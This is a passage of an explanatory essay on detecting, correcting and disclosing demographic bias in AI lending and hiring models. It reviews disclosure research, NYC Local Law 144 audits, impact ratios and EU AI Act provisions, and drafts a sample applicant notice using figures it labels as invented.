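Hiding an attribute works only if the rest of the file doesn't reveal it. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

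The edit that removed race greatly reduced the preference, even though it was built from scenarios that had nothing to do with colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it, rather than responding only to the prestige or region that a college also signals.

A bank can test its redaction by asking another model to guess each applicant's religion from the redacted file. If the guesses are clearly more accurate than always naming the most common religion, the files still contain clues to it. The bank can often reword a revealing detail without losing the relevant information. "Treasurer of a Hindu temple" could become "treasurer of a community organisation", which still shows experience with money. Deleting the line would make the applicant look less qualified.

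Blinding is also the wrong remedy when the attribute should affect the decision. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiments for this reason. The older scenarios they started from included a 20-year-old retired schoolteacher and a 100-year-old military recruit. Armies have legal age limits, so a model that ignored a recruit's age would be wrong. In such cases, someone has to decide how large the attribute's effect should be, then compare the measured effect with that figure instead of zero.

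Some corrections require knowing the attribute, such as when a college's algorithm uses race to adjust for bias in recommendation letters. Christian and Mazor also accept that knowing an attribute sometimes makes a decision fairer.

### Checking the corrected model

A bank should test a correction on applications it did not use to estimate the bias. Suppose it measured a bias of 3.7 points, with a standard error of 0.75, and subtracted 3.7. The average measured bias on the original applications would be exactly zero whatever the true bias was, but as much as 1.5 points could easily remain in either direction on new applications.

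The new test should use the complete system, including the final prompt, any redaction software, and the people involved. Those people may not catch the remaining bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated language models and picked up the models' biases. If a bank's loan officers make the final decision, the bank needs to measure how the attribute changes their decisions after they read the model's recommendation.

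The bank can easily miss a reversed bias if it tests only for the original one. The law school model would have passed a test that checked only whether it still penalised Black students. The bank should set its limit in both directions and apply it both overall and within the main subgroups. It should also repeat the test with indirect cues such as surnames and charities.

The bank should check separately whether the correction has made the model less accurate, since some of the instructions that narrowed the gaps between groups also pushed answers towards "yes". It can compare the approval rate before and after the correction, and run the model on past applications with known outcomes. It should also check that individual decisions stay close to the ones the model makes on properly redacted files.

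If the model remembers earlier decisions and their results, the bank should test it for bias again after it has been running for a while. The models in the hiring game started with no bias for or against the Tufa or the Weki, so a test before the first round would have found none.

The old disclosure no longer describes the corrected system, and neither may the model's own account of its biases. In some experiments, a model's explanations followed its changed behaviour, but a bank would have to compare them with the new measurements. A renewed disclosure should give the size of the bias before and after, the method of correction and its cost. With invented figures, it might read:

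The bank now removes statements of religion and applicants' surnames before the model reads a file. In 2,500 new pairs that differed only in the name of a charity, applicants linked to a Hindu charity were approved 0.6 percentage points more often than those linked to a Christian one (95% interval: −0.9 to 2.1). Before the change, the difference was 3.1 points. The overall approval rate fell from 59% to 58%, and the model still rejected 97 of 100 test applications that experienced loan officers had all rejected. The bank will repeat the test in six months, or sooner if it changes the model or the prompt.

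## Publishing a bias to the people affected

After a bank has measured a bias and corrected what it can, it has to decide whom to tell about the rest. Different people can act on different parts of a disclosure:

| Who | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model, warn other customers | The prompt, the model version and the pairs of files that show the bias |
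| Lender or employer | Hide the attribute, change the process, stop using the model | The effect on its own applications, with an interval and figures for the main subgroups |
| Regulator | Demand a new test, order changes, fine the lender | The counts behind the figure, and the files and access needed to repeat the test |
| Applicant | Ask for a review, complain, apply elsewhere | That a model was involved, which factors move it and in which direction, and how to challenge the result |

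Applicants are in the weakest position to detect a bias, because they see one decision and can't run counterfactual pairs through the bank's system. They may not suspect one either. *For Me or Against Me?* reports four studies in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when an AI system had made it than when a person had.

### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

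Telling people about a bias can leave them worse off. The best-known evidence comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), a study of human advisers with a conflict of interest. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

The experiment had 147 students estimate the value of six jars of coins. Some were advisers, who examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The others were clients, who read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for an accurate estimate. One group of advisers also earned more when the client was accurate. The rest earned more when the client's estimate was too high, and the clients of half of these advisers saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the suggestion.

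| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

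Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. The gap between the suggestion and the client's estimate grew by only about $2.50, which could have been chance. Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from clients, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average estimate of clients who knew about the conflict was almost exactly right. Their individual estimates were less accurate, because some clients discounted the advice far too much and others hardly at all. The fall in their earnings was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

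The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and a client who sensibly discounted it could do worse. A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses, avoided this problem. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to handwrite a disclosure. This time clients discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But Cain reports that the effects on earnings were similar to those in the coin study.

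Later work has not settled how general this is. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and also found that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse. They suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

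A lending model earns no commission and presumably feels no guilt, so the finding about advisers doesn't apply to it directly. It could apply to the bank, whose managers may feel that publishing a warning has fulfilled their duty. The finding about clients is more worrying for disclosure in general, because they got an honest warning that was impossible to miss and still didn't know how much to adjust.

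### When people learn that an AI system is biased

Recent experiments with AI systems also suggest that a generic warning does very little. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. The label probably failed because it added no information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

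More specific warnings don't always work, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. They chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time, compared with about 20% expected without the chatbot's influence. With a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the rate was 55.5%, which was not significantly lower. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which warning them about a writing assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence on their opinions.

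A warning can also make people reject good advice. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue truthfully against economic misconceptions that 2,144 Americans held. Telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it up to 28% less persuasive, a significantly larger effect than that of a notice about bias in general. Because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, the people who resisted it mostly kept a mistaken belief. In *GLEaN* (2026), people who saw evidence of bias in image generators trusted AI outputs in general less, which doesn't help them decide how far to trust a particular output.

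People may also tolerate a distortion that suits them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026) that AI assistance made writers seem more competent and more demographically privileged. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the assisted text after learning about them. Applicants whom a lending model favours probably won't complain about its bias.

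The experiment closest to lending seems more encouraging at first. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people decided whether to grant parole. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average absolute difference between a participant's denial rates for Black and white candidates was 27.1 percentage points when deciding alone, 18.8 with a recommendation, and 14.4 with a recommendation and the chart.

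The unequal numbers of decisions could explain most or all of that fall. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, because chance differences shrink as decisions accumulate. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers would not matter, but from these figures it seems that they did. Participants also agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it, and they were right only 60% of the time about which group it was unfair to.

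Nobody should expect readers to correct for a small bias themselves. A loan officer who knows about the 3.7-point religion effect can't tell which approvals it caused, and one who becomes stricter with every applicant from a minority religion may easily refuse too many. Leaving officers uninformed is no better, since people tend to adopt a model's biases, up to 90% of the time in a study that *BiasLab* cites. The bank should correct the bias in its software and publish any bias that remains, so that others can check it and applicants can contest it.

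### New York's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is an early attempt to make employers publish such figures. It applies to automated tools for assessing candidates for jobs or promotion, not to lending. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties starting at $500. Candidates can request an alternative to the tool, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

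In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city agency responsible for the law had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency did little proactive enforcement and reviewed employers' bias audits inadequately. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

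A notice about the audit, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the agency had particular difficulty spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and that applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. Applicants who don't know about the tool can't complain that an audit is missing, so a regulator that relies on complaints will tend to miss employers who disclosed nothing.

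### What an impact ratio can hide

The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If an employer selects 40% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 40/50, or 0.80. A long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination.

The ratio compares different people, whereas a counterfactual effect compares two versions of the same file. In this invented example, the model normally selects 70% of strong applicants and 30% of the others, but it selects 10 points fewer of each in group C:

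| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants, out of 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Strong applicants selected | 350 | 175 | 450 |
| Other applicants selected | 150 | 225 | 50 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Effect of belonging to the group | 0 | 0 | −10 points |

The model penalizes Group C, but the group still has a perfect ratio because its applications are stronger. Without the penalty, the model would select 600 of the group's members instead of 500. Group B has the worst ratio, even though changing an applicant's group from A to B would not change the result.

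A small bias can also be easy to miss when it is reported as a ratio. The approval rates in the invented loan test, 57.2% and 60.9%, give a ratio of 0.94, which an auditor who looked only for values below 0.80 would pass. A ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap, since rates of 4% and 5% give the same 0.80 as rates of 40% and 50%.

The ratio is still useful because it uses real applicants and outcomes, so it can expose a requirement that shuts out most of a group for no good reason. A test that changes only names would miss this. Group B's 0.80 is a reason to check whether the criteria for "strong" predict good work. An employer should publish both figures, with the selection rates behind the ratio.

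### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act puts more weight on explaining decisions. It classes AI used in recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk, as Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes. Three of its provisions bear on disclosure:

- Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, these must include how well it performs for particular groups.
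- Article 26 requires those organisations to monitor the system and to tell people when it makes or assists decisions about them.
- Article 86 lets a person whom such a decision significantly harms ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

These protections will arrive late because a set of amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The right in Article 86 depends on a system being high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it until the rules for those systems apply.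 The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that this kind of information changed almost nothing.

Even when the rules apply, a bank might answer a request under Article 86 with the model's own reasoning, which may leave out religion. The group figures under Article 13 could reveal what that reasoning omits, but they go to the bank, and the applicant has no general right to see them. New York's law makes employers publish group results but doesn't require them to explain any individual's result. Neither law requires disclosure of a counterfactual effect, which is how a result would change if only a trait such as religion were different.

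### A notice that an applicant could use

A useful notice would connect the published pattern to the applicant's own file. This one uses invented figures and continues the example of the bank that hides surnames and statements of religion:

> An AI model assessed your loan application, and a loan officer read its recommendation before refusing the loan. The model approves fewer applications written in informal English. In June 2026 we tested 2,500 applications in two versions that differed only in style, and the model approved 57% of the formal versions and 54% of the informal ones. The true difference is probably between 1.5 and 4.5 percentage points, or 15 to 45 loans in every 1,000 applications. We can't tell from this test whether style affected your result. We hide surnames and statements of religion from the model. In a separate test, it treated applicants linked to Hindu and Christian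 charities about equally, but the test could have missed a difference of up to 2 points. You have 60 days to ask for either or both of two free reviews, and you don't need to give a reason. In the first, we will run your application 100 times as you wrote it and 100 times in formal English, then send you the rewritten version and the number of approvals for each. In the second, a loan officer who has not seen the model's recommendation will decide your application again. If you disagree with the outcome, you can take this notice and our reply to the financial regulator. We will keep your file, the model version and our instructions to the model for two years so that the regulator can repeat the test. We will test the model again in December 2026 and stop using it if the difference could be larger than 5 points.

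Repeated runs can show whether style affected the applicant's own result, which the average can't. If the model approves the original 35 times and the formal version 70 times, style clearly mattered. If it approves the original twice and the formal version three times, something else explains the refusal. The applicant needs to see the rewritten version because the rewriting may have changed more than the style.

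With 100 runs of each, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. A model that shifts every informal application by the same 3 points would pass this check in nearly every individual case. This is why an applicant can get a fresh decision from a loan officer without proving that the bias affected them. The bank should also publish how often these reviews overturn a refusal, because applicants have little reason to ask for a review that never changes a decision.
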